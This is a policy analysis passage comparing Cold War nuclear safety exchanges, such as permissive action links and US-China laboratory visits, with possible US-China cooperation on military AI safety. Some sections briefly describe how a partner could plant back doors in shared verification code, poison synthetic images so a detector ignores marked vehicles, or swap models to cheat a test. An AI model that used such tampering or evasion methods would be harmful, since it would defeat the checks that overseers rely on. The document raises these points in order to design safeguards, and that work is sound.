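The Soviet and Pakistani cases can't be used to choose between the explanations, because all of them predict what happened. Telling the Soviet Union about a simple switch took one speech and didn't help anyone acquire weapons. With Pakistan, nearly every consideration weighed against sharing. The New York Times reporters David Sanger and William Broad wrote in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan to guard its weapons, on equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, while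 holding back PALs. Pakistan first tested a weapon in 1998. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested before 1967, and it forbids helping any others to acquire such weapons, so American lawyers had a serious objection. Pakistani officials also objected, because they suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch for turning their weapons off.

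China is a better test. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request back to Washington. According to Hecker, officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused, saying the NPT did not allow such help, and Agnew thought the decision very short-sighted.

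The treaty seems a poor reason in China's case. China exploded its first bomb in 1964, so it met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state even though it did not join until 1992. Other American secrecy laws may well have been an obstacle. But the officials didn't say that a PAL was too complicated to explain, and they could have described a four-digit switch to the Chinese at no more risk than McNaughton had taken twenty years earlier.

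On Ding's theory, the Chinese presumably wanted the part that a speech can't convey, because the principle had been public since 1962. That seems plausible, although Agnew's account, as Hecker relays it, doesn't settle which version they had in mind. The refusal may not have kept the technology from them for long. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

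Ding is probably right that complexity limits what a willing government can share, but the history of the laboratory exchanges suggests that unwillingness is often the bigger obstacle.

### Measuring each other's explosions

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked side by side in 1988, on how to measure underground nuclear tests, a problem that diplomats had failed to solve. A 1974 treaty limited these tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but neither country had ratified it, and American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The Soviet side preferred to measure explosions from seismic waves recorded far away, while the Americans wanted to bury a cable close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the energy of the explosion.

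In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country set up instruments at the other's test site and measured the yield of one explosion there, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The measuring cable ran so close to the bomb that it might also pick up signals revealing how the bomb worked. The hosts therefore had a say in what equipment the visitors used and could block signals unrelated to yield.

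The experiment ended because it had achieved its purpose. The two governments agreed new verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Hecker traces the later programme with Russia partly to the group of scientists who had spent months solving practical problems together during the experiment.

This is a good precedent for rivals who want to check a claim without exposing a design. It had an advantage, though, because both sides already agreed on the single physical quantity they wanted to know and argued only over how to measure it.

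### American scientists in Russian laboratories

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its weapons institutes had little money, a great deal of plutonium and uranium, and thousands of people who knew how to make bombs. Early in 1992 the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites, which until then had been closed to almost all foreigners.

The laboratories began with basic physics, including the use of explosives to generate powerful bursts of electrical energy for fusion research. Both sides could do this work without discussing warheads, and it gave underpaid Russian scientists a reason to stay where they were. The laboratories then worked on protecting nuclear material with better locks, sensors and records of who held what. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement that let specialists exchange unclassified information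 on the safety and security of warheads themselves.

The scientists began with research, which Hecker (2026) says is always the best place to build trust and a working relationship. Keeping the work unclassified was meant to protect secrets, but the scientists also had to judge for themselves where a conversation should stop. It helped that they met as equals. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so neither side needed the other's help to build a bomb.

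The exchanges ran alongside a much larger American aid programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, call the combined work instrumental in reducing the dangers from scattered weapons, badly guarded material and underemployed scientists. Both worked on such programmes, so they may be biased, and prevented thefts are hard to count. Even so, Russian sites were in such bad condition in 1992 that better fences and inventories must have done some good.

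As the Russian state recovered, its officials needed American money less and had less patience with American visitors. The remaining work collapsed after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Late that year Russia told the United States that it would stop accepting most help with protecting nuclear material, and in 2016 it suspended an agreement on nuclear research. The programme had lasted more than twenty years, far longer than the emergency that started it.

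This case fits Ding's theory and the political explanation equally well. Complex help followed years of contact, as Ding's theory predicts, but few people in Washington in 1992 wanted to be blamed if a Russian warhead was stolen, which could also explain the help.

### The exchanges with China

Chinese and American weapons scientists had also known each other for years. Chinese delegations visited Los Alamos from 1978, at first for basic physics and energy research. The 1988 delegation included Yu Min, whom many in China call the father of its hydrogen bomb. In 1990 a group from Los Alamos toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites.

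Both sides were gathering intelligence as well as making friends. Three of the five people on the 1990 trip worked on foreign intelligence analysis, and their hosts knew it. Agnew had earlier brought home pieces of rock from Lop Nur so that colleagues could study how the ground there carries seismic waves, which would help them estimate the size of Chinese tests. The two sides didn't always give each other the same access. In 1994, Chinese weapons officials asked to see the Nevada test site, and the Department of Energy refused.

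Later that year Hecker led a delegation to Mianyang to visit the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which develops China's nuclear weapons. He found the scientists candid and the facilities primitive, and thought he had learned far more about the Chinese programme than any American before him. But CAEP exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur that same week, and he found out only afterwards. According to the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, whose 2025 book Hecker cites, the explosion tested the principles of a more advanced warhead.

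Hecker wanted a programme like the one with Russia. He proposed starting with basic science and including nuclear weapons safety, in which his hosts had shown particular interest. The State Department approved scientific contacts in July 1994 but confined them to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and tracking nuclear material. A committee drawn from six government bodies oversaw every exchange. Many officials in Washington feared espionage and suspected China of links with the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

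These limits protected warhead secrets by excluding warheads from the programme. They also sidelined China's weapons designers, the people Hecker most wanted to reach. As the work spread to other American laboratories and to Chinese civilian institutes, Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with them.

The remaining cooperation was useful but modest. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The main achievement was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at a civilian institute in Beijing, where American and Chinese specialists showed officials how to combine guards, sensors and accounting into one system for protecting nuclear material. The demonstration came almost four years after the State Department's letter.

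Hecker hoped that success would open the way to cooperation on weapons safety, but a political scandal intervened. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had given the CIA evidence that China held detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine warhead. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American weapons, and Brandt and Hecker say it also accused China of using the exchange programme to spy.

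The press then followed an investigation of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. The government held him in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage from the alleged spying for the head of the CIA. It found that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, and had probably used it to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel saw no sign yet that the stolen information had improved China's deployed weapons. Hecker accepts these findings, but says that nobody has ever proved the accusations of spying at Los Alamos. He ran the laboratory for most of the period in question, so he isn't a neutral judge.

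The dates help his case a little. The informant came forward in 1995, before the first workshop, so the joint projects can't have been the source of the informant's material. The earlier visits still could have been, and a programme that hasn't leaked yet may leak later. The Jeremiah panel thought the government should study the value of laboratory contacts for safety and weapons control before giving them up. Congress was unwilling to do that. American agencies discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut off the laboratories altogether.

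### Two conditions that nobody would sign

The attempt to restart the programme is the part of the story that technology explains least well. In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of CAEP, told Hecker that he favoured resuming cooperation. The general in charge of Chinese weapons research first wanted a letter from the American government saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides.

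Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get agreement on the word "legal", but he could not get Bush administration officials to write that the United States had benefited, because the Cox committee had persuaded so many of them that it hadn't. The Chinese side would not give way. Many Chinese people had believed the committee and sneered at the pioneers of China's nuclear weapons programme, who were hurt that even friends and relatives seemed to believe the accusations. The Obama administration didn't write the letter either, and the joint programme never resumed.

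The technology had not changed and the scientists still trusted one another, which by Ding's account should have favoured cooperation. The obstacle was half a sentence that no American official could risk signing.

The two sides also wanted to discuss different subjects. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of CAEP's 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear material and related matters, the subjects Washington was most willing to discuss. His colleagues wanted to work on basic science. Hu acknowledged that China's scientific base was smaller and that joint work would let it catch up more cheaply. Hecker proposed going slowly, with a list of benefits, risks and precautions for every topic, because China had carried out only about 45 nuclear tests and had more to learn than Russia.

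Less sensitive work continued. The two countries held another demonstration in 2005, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics they improved security at 11 facilities, across eight sites, that held dangerous radioactive sources. In 2016 they opened a training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. From 2014 to 2020 Stanford University ran workshops with Chinese nuclear experts, many from CAEP's institutes. Brandt and Hecker explain that the organisers avoided sensitive technology by discussing threats and what a security system must be able to do, and left each country to build its own. In a typical session, participants worked through an imagined attack with a dirty bomb, an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. The pandemic stopped the workshops.

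Hecker believes that American help greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, and says that the weapons complex benefited by learning from China's civilian institutes. Elsewhere in the same account, he says he isn't sure how much the weapons complex adopted, because the Americans lost direct contact with it. The second statement seems safer to rely on, because the improvement is well documented at civilian sites but mostly inferred at the sites that hold warheads.

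His account also gives the critics a good argument, though he doesn't make it himself. A rival can learn a lot from watching how good engineers work, and a list of forbidden topics doesn't prevent that. He thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how Americans organised a weapons laboratory, trained its people and checked computer codes against experiments. CAEP later rebuilt itself along American lines, and he now considers it competitive in most of the technologies for maintaining warheads without testing. But China did most of this after 1999, using published material and scientists who had trained in the West, so little of the credit or blame belongs to the exchanges.

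After the exchanges with the United States ended, China's weapons institutes kept working with Russia's, as they had since the early 1990s. A letter that CAEP's president sent to two Russian laboratories in 2020 refers to their continuing cooperation. In the open sources that Hecker reviewed, this work was mostly on science relevant to weapons, with little on safety or the protection of nuclear material. By cutting off the exchanges, the United States gave up its insight into the Chinese programme, and China's remaining partner seems to have cared less about accidents.

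American and Chinese experts still meet unofficially, and in July 2026 they held two days of talks at the training centre near Beijing. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that helped to organise the talks, says that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security (NTI, 2026).

### Where AI safety methods fit, and where the comparison fails

AI safety methods fall all along Ding's scale. The easiest to share are rules and ideas that one official could explain to another over lunch. One example would be a requirement to check the original documents before circulating an AI-generated intelligence report, which might have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship. Sharing this rule, like sharing the idea of the four-digit switch, would reveal nothing about anyone's systems.

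Adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model fail, is somewhere in the middle because the idea is simple but doing it well takes practice. The hard end includes methods that examine a model's internal calculations or change how developers train it. These resemble one-point safety because applying them requires knowing a good deal about the particular model.

RAND concludes from the PAL case that technical help meant to make Chinese AI safer might also make it more capable, so it may be wiser to discuss risk-management procedures or incident reporting. These are easier subjects and sensible ones for a first meeting. As a general rule, though, the advice could be too cautious, since McNaughton conveyed a useful technical idea about PALs at almost no risk. The risk of sharing depends on how much the other side has to see before it can use the idea.

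In several ways, though, AI is unlike a warhead, and the differences don't all point in the same direction.

Software is easy to copy. The Soviet Union had to design and build its own lock after hearing about one, whereas a state that receives a program for testing AI models has the tool itself. It can run the program on a thousand systems the same day, alter it, or pass it to a third country, and the sender can't get it back. Sharing therefore takes much less effort than it did for nuclear engineers, but is much harder to limit. The ease of sharing software may also weaken Ding's argument, because programmers can put into code some of the know-how that once required a year of visits. Code probably can't capture all of it, since users still need to judge which tests suit a given role and what the results mean.

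The objection that making a rival's systems more reliable strengthens its military applies to much AI safety work, but hardly to a permissive action link (PAL), which doesn't affect how well a warhead destroys its target. The nuclear cases offer little guidance on this problem because the Americans mostly avoided it by limiting their help to locks, fences and inventories.

Another difference is that governments owned the nuclear laboratories and employed or paid almost everyone who mattered. In 1994 the director of CAEP could approve visits by foreign scientists on his own signature, provided that no foreign officials came with them. Private companies build most of the leading AI models, so a defence ministry that wants to share a safety method may find that the method belongs to a supplier with commercial secrets to protect and customers in other countries. An agreement between two governments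 might not reach the engineers who understand the problem.

AI researchers start with far more contact than the weapons designers had. Many studied at the same universities, and they publish much of their work and read each other's. If complex cooperation depends on trust between specialists, much of it already exists. But the Chinese exchanges show that such trust is not always enough, since Hecker and Hu stayed on good terms after the scandal and still could not restart the programme.

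Some AI safety methods would also be harder to share because they depend on access to the model. A coded switch could guard many kinds of weapon because it controlled whether the weapon would arm and did not alter the nuclear design. By contrast, a detector might be trained to recognise from a model's internal activity when the model is about to give a false answer. It would learn the patterns of that one model and would normally need retraining to work on another. To help a rival use the method, researchers would need access to the rival's model or would have to teach the rival's staff to do everything themselves. No military is likely to grant that access, and the teaching would require the kind of long contact that politics cut short in China.

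The Joint Verification Experiment offers a partial way round this. A visiting team could put agreed questions to a model and record the answers without seeing how the model works, much as the visitors in Nevada measured an explosion without seeing the bomb. But unlike yield, reliability isn't a single number, and a model may do well on the agreed questions and badly in a war. The hosts could also present a different model from the one they intend to use, a substitution that would be harder to make with a 100-kiloton underground explosion.

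The time it takes to arrange cooperation may be the worst problem. Warhead designs stay in service for decades, so a safety lesson that took four years to arrange was still useful. Developers replace language models much faster, so joint work on a particular model would often be out of date before the legal arrangements were finished. This favours methods that still work when the model changes, and scientists who already know whom to contact. RAND similarly says of the locks that a record of contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation. In the Chinese case, the specialists had that record but still needed someone in Washington to sign the letter.

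## Which research topics rivals could share

A government willing to work with a rival on AI safety would reveal much more by sharing research on some subjects than on others. Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers mostly from British and American universities and think tanks, compare how sharing work in each of four technical areas could harm the country that shared it. They focus mainly on the United States and China.

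Scientists in the United States and China already publish a good deal together. Since 2017, American papers on AI safety have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, although most have no foreign co-author. Much of what a new joint project might leak has therefore already been published, and the danger is that it would leak unpublished work.

### Four ways joint research could backfire

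Safety research can make AI more capable as a side effect. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they like. This makes harmful answers rarer, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, including military ones. If two countries improved such a method together, they would advance what the best AI systems anywhere can do. A state may dislike this even if its rival gains no more than it does, because it wanted the gain for itself or wanted nobody to have it.

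The gains may also be unequal. When one state leads in AI, its partner may gain not only the project's results but also whatever it learns from the leader's staff and equipment.

Some safety work exposes secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which would also help someone planning to attack it.

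Finally, joint work can give a rival a direct way to do harm. A partner could hide a back door (a secret way past a program's protections) in software that both sides will use. It could also use shared computers for a harmful purpose.

Bucknall and colleagues don't claim this list is complete. Armed forces would probably worry most about unequal gains and exposed secrets, since an advance that helps both sides equally leaves the balance between them roughly unchanged.

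### How the four areas compare

The table gives the ratings that Bucknall and colleagues assigned. They put no numbers behind the words, and they rated nothing worse than moderate.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances a rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a rival means to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
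| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

A verification mechanism is a technical procedure that lets one party check another's claim about an AI system or its hardware. Verification is narrower than evaluation. An evaluator might try to discover what data a developer used to train a model, whereas a verifier only checks the developer's claim that it trained the model on a particular dataset.

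Keeping verification narrow limits the risks. Checking how much computing power went into a model doesn't improve the model, and the two sides can agree in advance to check only what they are willing to reveal. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but the aircraft could carry only certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the observed country could inspect them before the flight.

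The remaining danger comes from verifying compliance. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips also sees how the owner guards it. Engineers who build checks into a chip may need to know that chip in detail, although some proposed designs would work with any chip. A partner who helps write the verification software could plant a flaw and later use it to fake compliance.

For military AI, the most useful branch of this research is probably the verifiable audit, a test whose reported result outsiders can confirm. In one cryptographic approach, the developer publishes a digital fingerprint of its model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. After the test, the developer proves mathematically that a model with that fingerprint gave the recorded answers, without handing the model over. This would make it much harder for the test's host to substitute a better model for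 the one it had promised to test. However, the proof would not show that the army later fielded the same model, and the methods are still new.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a rule about when a developer must stop and reassess a model. They have the lowest rating on every risk because they mostly record what everyone already knows. They can reveal even less if they specify outcomes instead of methods. For example, two states could agree that an early warning system should keep working when it loses a sensor, without having to explain how their own systems do this.

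The main problem with protocols is political. Bucknall and colleagues point out that states and companies often use standard-setting to advance their own interests. For example, Chinese participants largely pushed through some international telecoms standards. World trade rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones, and Chinese actors have used this requirement to justify imposing those standards on foreign companies. But Bucknall and colleagues say such misuse is still the exception and the most influential standards bodies continue to work well.

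Infrastructure includes the computers and general software that researchers use. It scores worse because it has so many uses. For example, a cluster bought for safety experiments can also train a cyber weapon. However, some infrastructure is harmless. Britain's AI Safety Institute and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation each publish general software for testing AI models, and sharing it reveals little about anyone's secrets.

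Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it does it. Testers often look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and those methods are useful to anyone. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers have built the instruction into some of their products. A good test of a dangerous skill also helps a rival measure its progress towards that skill. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking require specialist knowledge that governments keep secret, whereas tests for false or biased answers usually don't. Some governments already test models together, which may require one side to give the other access to its model.

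Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification mechanisms and protocols are the easier places to start, but that states shouldn't avoid the other two research areas. The ratings for verification and evaluations differ by only half a step on three of the four risks and are the same on the fourth. How a project is set up may matter as much as its research area.

### What the ratings leave out

These ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues didn't measure how much information past projects had leaked, and another group could reasonably have rated some of the "minimal" risks "moderate". None of the 22 researchers lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution. Chinese experts might worry more, for instance, about back doors in American software or about export controls that could cut them off halfway through a project.

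The group also rated only the drawbacks of cooperation in each area and chose not to assess the benefits. This is a serious gap for anyone using the table to pick a project, because a joint glossary would rate very well even if it did little to improve reliability. Evaluations have the most direct effect on reliability because they find faults in models, but they are one of the two areas where the group considers cooperation harder.

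Whether shared evaluation methods or verification would help more depends on why a state is skipping its tests. If it wants a head start, shared methods could make testing quick enough to be worth doing, as in the worked example of two states deciding whether to field a model early. If it is willing to test but fears that its rival won't, verification could provide evidence of whether the rival is testing. Protocols help a little in both cases by settling what counts as a proper test.

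The group also did not assess military systems specifically. Its examples come mostly from civilian models and the companies that build them. Cooperation in any of the four areas would probably be riskier for a targeting tool, because details of the model, its data and its weaknesses would also be military secrets. A protocol for testing missile defence software would have very little public work to draw on, unlike one for testing chatbots.

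### More cautious advice, and less

In January 2025, RAND advised favoring risk management and incident reporting over technical work when cooperating with China. It based this advice partly on three examples of how safety techniques can pass on capabilities. Feedback training can teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom. A test that measures how well a model helps hackers could also be used to train a model to help them. And interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside a model, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese developers who can't buy the best American chips.

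RAND responds to the argument that China would discover the same things anyway by saying that even a few months' lead could matter. It also raises the specifically military objection that better safety methods could encourage China to put slightly safer but still unreliable systems into roles where they might start a crisis. American officials similarly feared that nuclear locks might lead Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness because it trusted the locks.

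The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it, while American officials were still debating how to do it. RAND concedes that even non-technical advice can make a rival confident enough to go faster, but such advice at least avoids the most sensitive details.

Read strictly, this would rule out joint research on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the easiest areas to cooperate on. That seems too strict, because the word "technical" covers both methods for confirming a test result and methods for training a better model, which have little in common. It would be more useful to ask what a partner could build with the knowledge.

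In their 2024 IAPS brief on unofficial talks, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams consider a subject low-risk if people can discuss it without unpublished technical details or unpublished information about what a country's AI can do. Many subjects meet this standard, including national regulation, lessons from testing models before release, red lines that no developer should cross, and ways to keep dangerous AI from spreading to other countries.

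Guest and Williams also allow some technical exchange, where a safety method does little to make a model more useful. One such field is multi-agent safety, which studies how separate AI systems behave when they interact. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when simple trading programs reacted to one another and share prices plunged. Similarly, if two countries' automated cyber defences each treated the other's reaction as a new attack, both could escalate while working as designed. Neither country could find this fault by testing only its own software, which makes the subject unusually suitable for rivals to share.

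The IAPS brief also explains accidental disclosure well. If someone at a meeting mentions that a company has begun testing its models for a dangerous skill, the others may infer that the models are close to having it. Similarly, an officer who asked detailed questions about collisions in large drone swarms would reveal something about his own country's drones. The brief covers only subjects on the agenda, not the espionage that can happen around any such meeting.

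These three groups overlap a little, since two of the 22 researchers worked at RAND and one at IAPS. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) go further in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. They argue that the United States has an interest in developing more precise shared practices with China, including control techniques that keep AI agents within safe environments.

### A common format for reporting failures

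Two defence ministries could agree on one form for recording AI failures. Each entry might state what the system was for, what it did, what it should have done, what was unusual about the conditions, how someone noticed the failure, and what fixed it. An entry for the false report about the Chinese ship could describe the chatbot's mistake, the missing check and the late discovery without mentioning the ship, the command or the signals intelligence.

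Designing an incident-reporting form carries almost no risk under any of the four headings. The form involves no models or secret data, and it can't contain a back door. Agreeing on what counts as an incident is harder, and Bucknall and colleagues see that agreement as the foundation for compatible national reporting systems. Existing public databases depend on news stories, so they miss failures that journalists never hear about, which probably include most military failures.

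Exchanging completed fault reports is riskier. An opponent that learns a detector fails in heavy rain could move its tanks in that weather. A rival could also invent reports to make engineers look for faults that don't exist, or leave out its worst failures. The ministries could reduce these risks by sharing a report only after fixing the fault and removing the system's name.

Pooling reports would help most with rare faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states each use a similar tool 2,500 times a year, that a fault appears on average once in 5,000 uses, and that nobody recognises it as a pattern until two reports of it are in the same file. If the failures are independent, each state alone has about a 9 percent chance of recognising the fault within a year. Pooling reports raises the chance to about 26 percent. The benefit would shrink if the two states' tools failed in different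 ways.

A common form for reporting failures would be worthwhile even if the two ministries never exchanged reports. Each would have a better record of its own failures, and they could start exchanging reports later without converting years of incompatible files. This is slower work than the hotline for military AI incidents described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, but it can help engineers prevent accidents.

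### A robustness test on synthetic sensor data

A robustness test measures how much worse a system performs when conditions change. Two states could build one together using synthetic data, which is simulated rather than recorded. Their engineers would create imaginary vehicles and terrain, then add smoke, rain, decoys and broken sensors. They could include people somersaulting or hiding under boxes, as the Marines did to fool a detector. Each state would run the test on its own systems at home.

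A shared test would probably not advance the global frontier much, although any hard test encourages developers to chase a better score. The more serious problem is that a rival can use the test to improve its weapons. For instance, a rival that learns smoke defeats its detector can train the detector on smoke. The state with the weaker testing methods would probably gain more.

Synthetic data protects the actual recordings, but a realistic simulation of a sensor can reveal how the sensor works. Engineers can avoid this by simulating a generic camera or radar that nobody uses. Each side would also have to keep its scores private because, as IAPS warns, a state that reveals its AI to be fragile shows its rivals where to strike. Instead of sharing scores, each side could report that it had run the whole test and suggest changes to the test.

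A partner could also sabotage the simulated images by adding a small mark to certain vehicles and labelling those vehicles as empty ground. A detector trained on such images might learn to ignore anything that carried the mark, including a real tank. The obvious defence is for each side to use the shared images only for testing and to generate its own from code that both have inspected.

These precautions make the test less informative, because a detector that does well on simulated smoke can do badly on real smoke, and a generic radar has different faults from the one on the ship. The test can still show which kinds of problems deserve a closer look, but each military would then have to repeat the work in secret with its own data.

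Both sides would gain most from fewer false alarms in early warning systems, but these systems use some of the most secret sensors, so a shared simulation of them would have to be especially crude. A sensible compromise might be to start with something both sides want to recognise and neither wants to attack, such as civilian airliners.

### A shared computing cluster

Some safety research needs enormous computing power because the models are so large. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a group of states working together might need to build and run its own cluster. The states could also use it to test verification mechanisms, since each would want proof of what the others were doing on the machines.

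Supporters often call a large joint project of this kind a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The phrase covers very different plans. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) notes that people disagree about whether such a body should train the most advanced models, develop socially useful applications or do basic research, and whether it should be one building, a network or a fund. Brundage writes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that some versions would absorb existing AI development while others would run alongside it. He wasn't sure he wanted to keep using the term.

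The proposals also differ in whether they include rivals. Stanford HAI (2022), a university institute for AI research, proposed a multilateral institute with its own laboratory at an established academic institution. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, would begin with European states and trusted partners such as Britain and Canada, with tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher whose plan the Future of Life Institute published, would move training of the most advanced models into one international facility. Under his plan, a separate agency would monitor computing, and only countries that verifiably committed to safe practices could import large numbers of chips. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) want the two rivals to jointly back the world's best AI laboratory.

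Duncan Cass-Beggs, Matthew da Mota and Abhiram Reddy of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, examine how states might design a joint laboratory if they became worried enough about highly advanced AI to want one. PYMNTS, a trade news site, summarises their paper.

A shared cluster poses all four risks to a serious degree, whatever its design. The chips that run a safety experiment can also train a more powerful model, and the partner with fewer chips gains more from access to them. American export controls exist partly to keep advanced chips from China, and a cluster open to Chinese researchers would let them use chips that the United States won't sell to their country. Building the cluster might expose details of national computing systems, and a partner could tamper with the equipment or run something harmful on it. Bucknall and colleagues point out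 that partners are more likely to notice misuse on a shared machine, but the partners can't see how a visiting researcher uses the knowledge after going home.

The best-known example of rivals sharing large research equipment is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France whose members include China, Russia and the United States. It shows that such a project can continue when relations between its members are bad, but also that it can be slow. Bucknall and colleagues describe ITER as nine years behind schedule, with private fusion companies on course to overtake it. According to ITER's own account of its diplomatic history, which draws on the historian Anna Åberg, compromise extends even to the building site, where German welders may have Indian supervisors and follow French nuclear safety rules. A nine-year delay would make an AI laboratory useless, since companies would have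 replaced the models it was built to study many times by then.

ITER is also relevant to the fear that cooperation will help a rival. Asia Times reports that China obtained resources from ITER and from French companies while developing its own specialists, partly by sending students to the United States. This was hardly an abuse, since the purpose of ITER was to share, but a sceptic would expect a joint AI laboratory to help a rival in the same way.

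Fusion is also easier to share because nobody yet makes money from it. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaign proposal partly modelled on ITER, notes that its laboratory would work on AI technologies already expected to bring large economic benefits within a predictable time. The laboratory's supporters may see those benefits as a reason to invest, but the partners would also have more to fight over.

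A jointly run cluster would do little for military reliability. No army is likely to put its targeting model on a computer that its opponent helps to run, so researchers could study only public models there. They could get much of the same benefit by agreeing on an experiment, running it on separate computers in each country and comparing the results. This would be coordination rather than collaboration, and it would need no new building.

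### Safeguards

Partners can reduce the danger of back doors by developing software in the open. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code for verification mechanisms and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Cryptographers have long worked this way. In 2001 the United States adopted an encryption standard designed by two Belgians, after a public contest in which experts from many countries tried to break the entries. But openness works only if someone acts on the flaws that reviewers find. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that a published American standard for generating random numbers could contain a back door, and the US standards agency did not withdraw it until 2014.

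Publishing also makes the work available to everyone, including third countries and armed groups. It therefore suits tools for checking claims or running tests, which do little harm if widely used, but it is a poor choice for anything that describes how to defeat a particular kind of system.

Separate test environments can help when one side wants to keep its model private and the other wants to keep its test questions private. The two sides can load the model and the questions into a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to read, and only the agreed result comes out. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that can keep test data private. Both sides would still have to trust the processor's maker, and Chinese officials might be as suspicious of an American chip as Pakistani officials were of American nuclear locks.

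Before working with partners in rival countries, universities usually have to check names against sanctions lists, ask how someone could misuse the findings, and consult export-control lists, which cover items such as encryption software. Companies also face rules on foreign investment. Bucknall and colleagues find that these checks provide little information about the risks of a particular technology. For a joint AI project, reviewers would need to examine each program, data set and training method separately, because a harmless test may come with a sensitive technique for getting the best performance from a model.

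The usual checks also cover a foreign collaborator's military links. That is sensible for a university, but a project on military reliability needs people who know how soldiers use these systems and what goes wrong. US limits on the laboratory exchanges with China kept out their equivalents, the weapons designers. Two governments that wanted better military AI would have to approve some people with military experience by name, or rely on civilian researchers to pass on the lessons.

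## Joint testing by government AI safety institutes

Bucknall and colleagues rate tests of AI models as harder for rivals to share than verification methods or written procedures, but friendly governments already share them. Since November 2024, their AI safety institutes have published three joint tests through an international network. The tests were small and none involved a weapon, but they are useful because they show how far competent laboratories can disagree about the same model and what it takes to get them to agree.

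### The network and its members

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco a year later. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the network promised to share research results "as appropriate", which leaves each member free to withhold any results it chooses.

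The British and American institutes and the international network have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the initials AISI, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

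China is not a member of the network. It has a rough counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but that body has not taken part in the joint tests. Singapore and Australia ran the network's tests of models in Mandarin in early 2025. The exercises are therefore evidence about cooperation between friendly governments, and rivals would find every step harder.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
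|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), Britain (hacking) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), Britain (hacking) |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in each part |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, hacking | Fraud, data leaks, hacking |
| Most languages in one test | 14 | 10 | 9 |

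### Three scores for one model

In the autumn of 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams separately tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They chose old and fairly easy benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) because they mainly wanted to learn about testing rather than about the model's ability.

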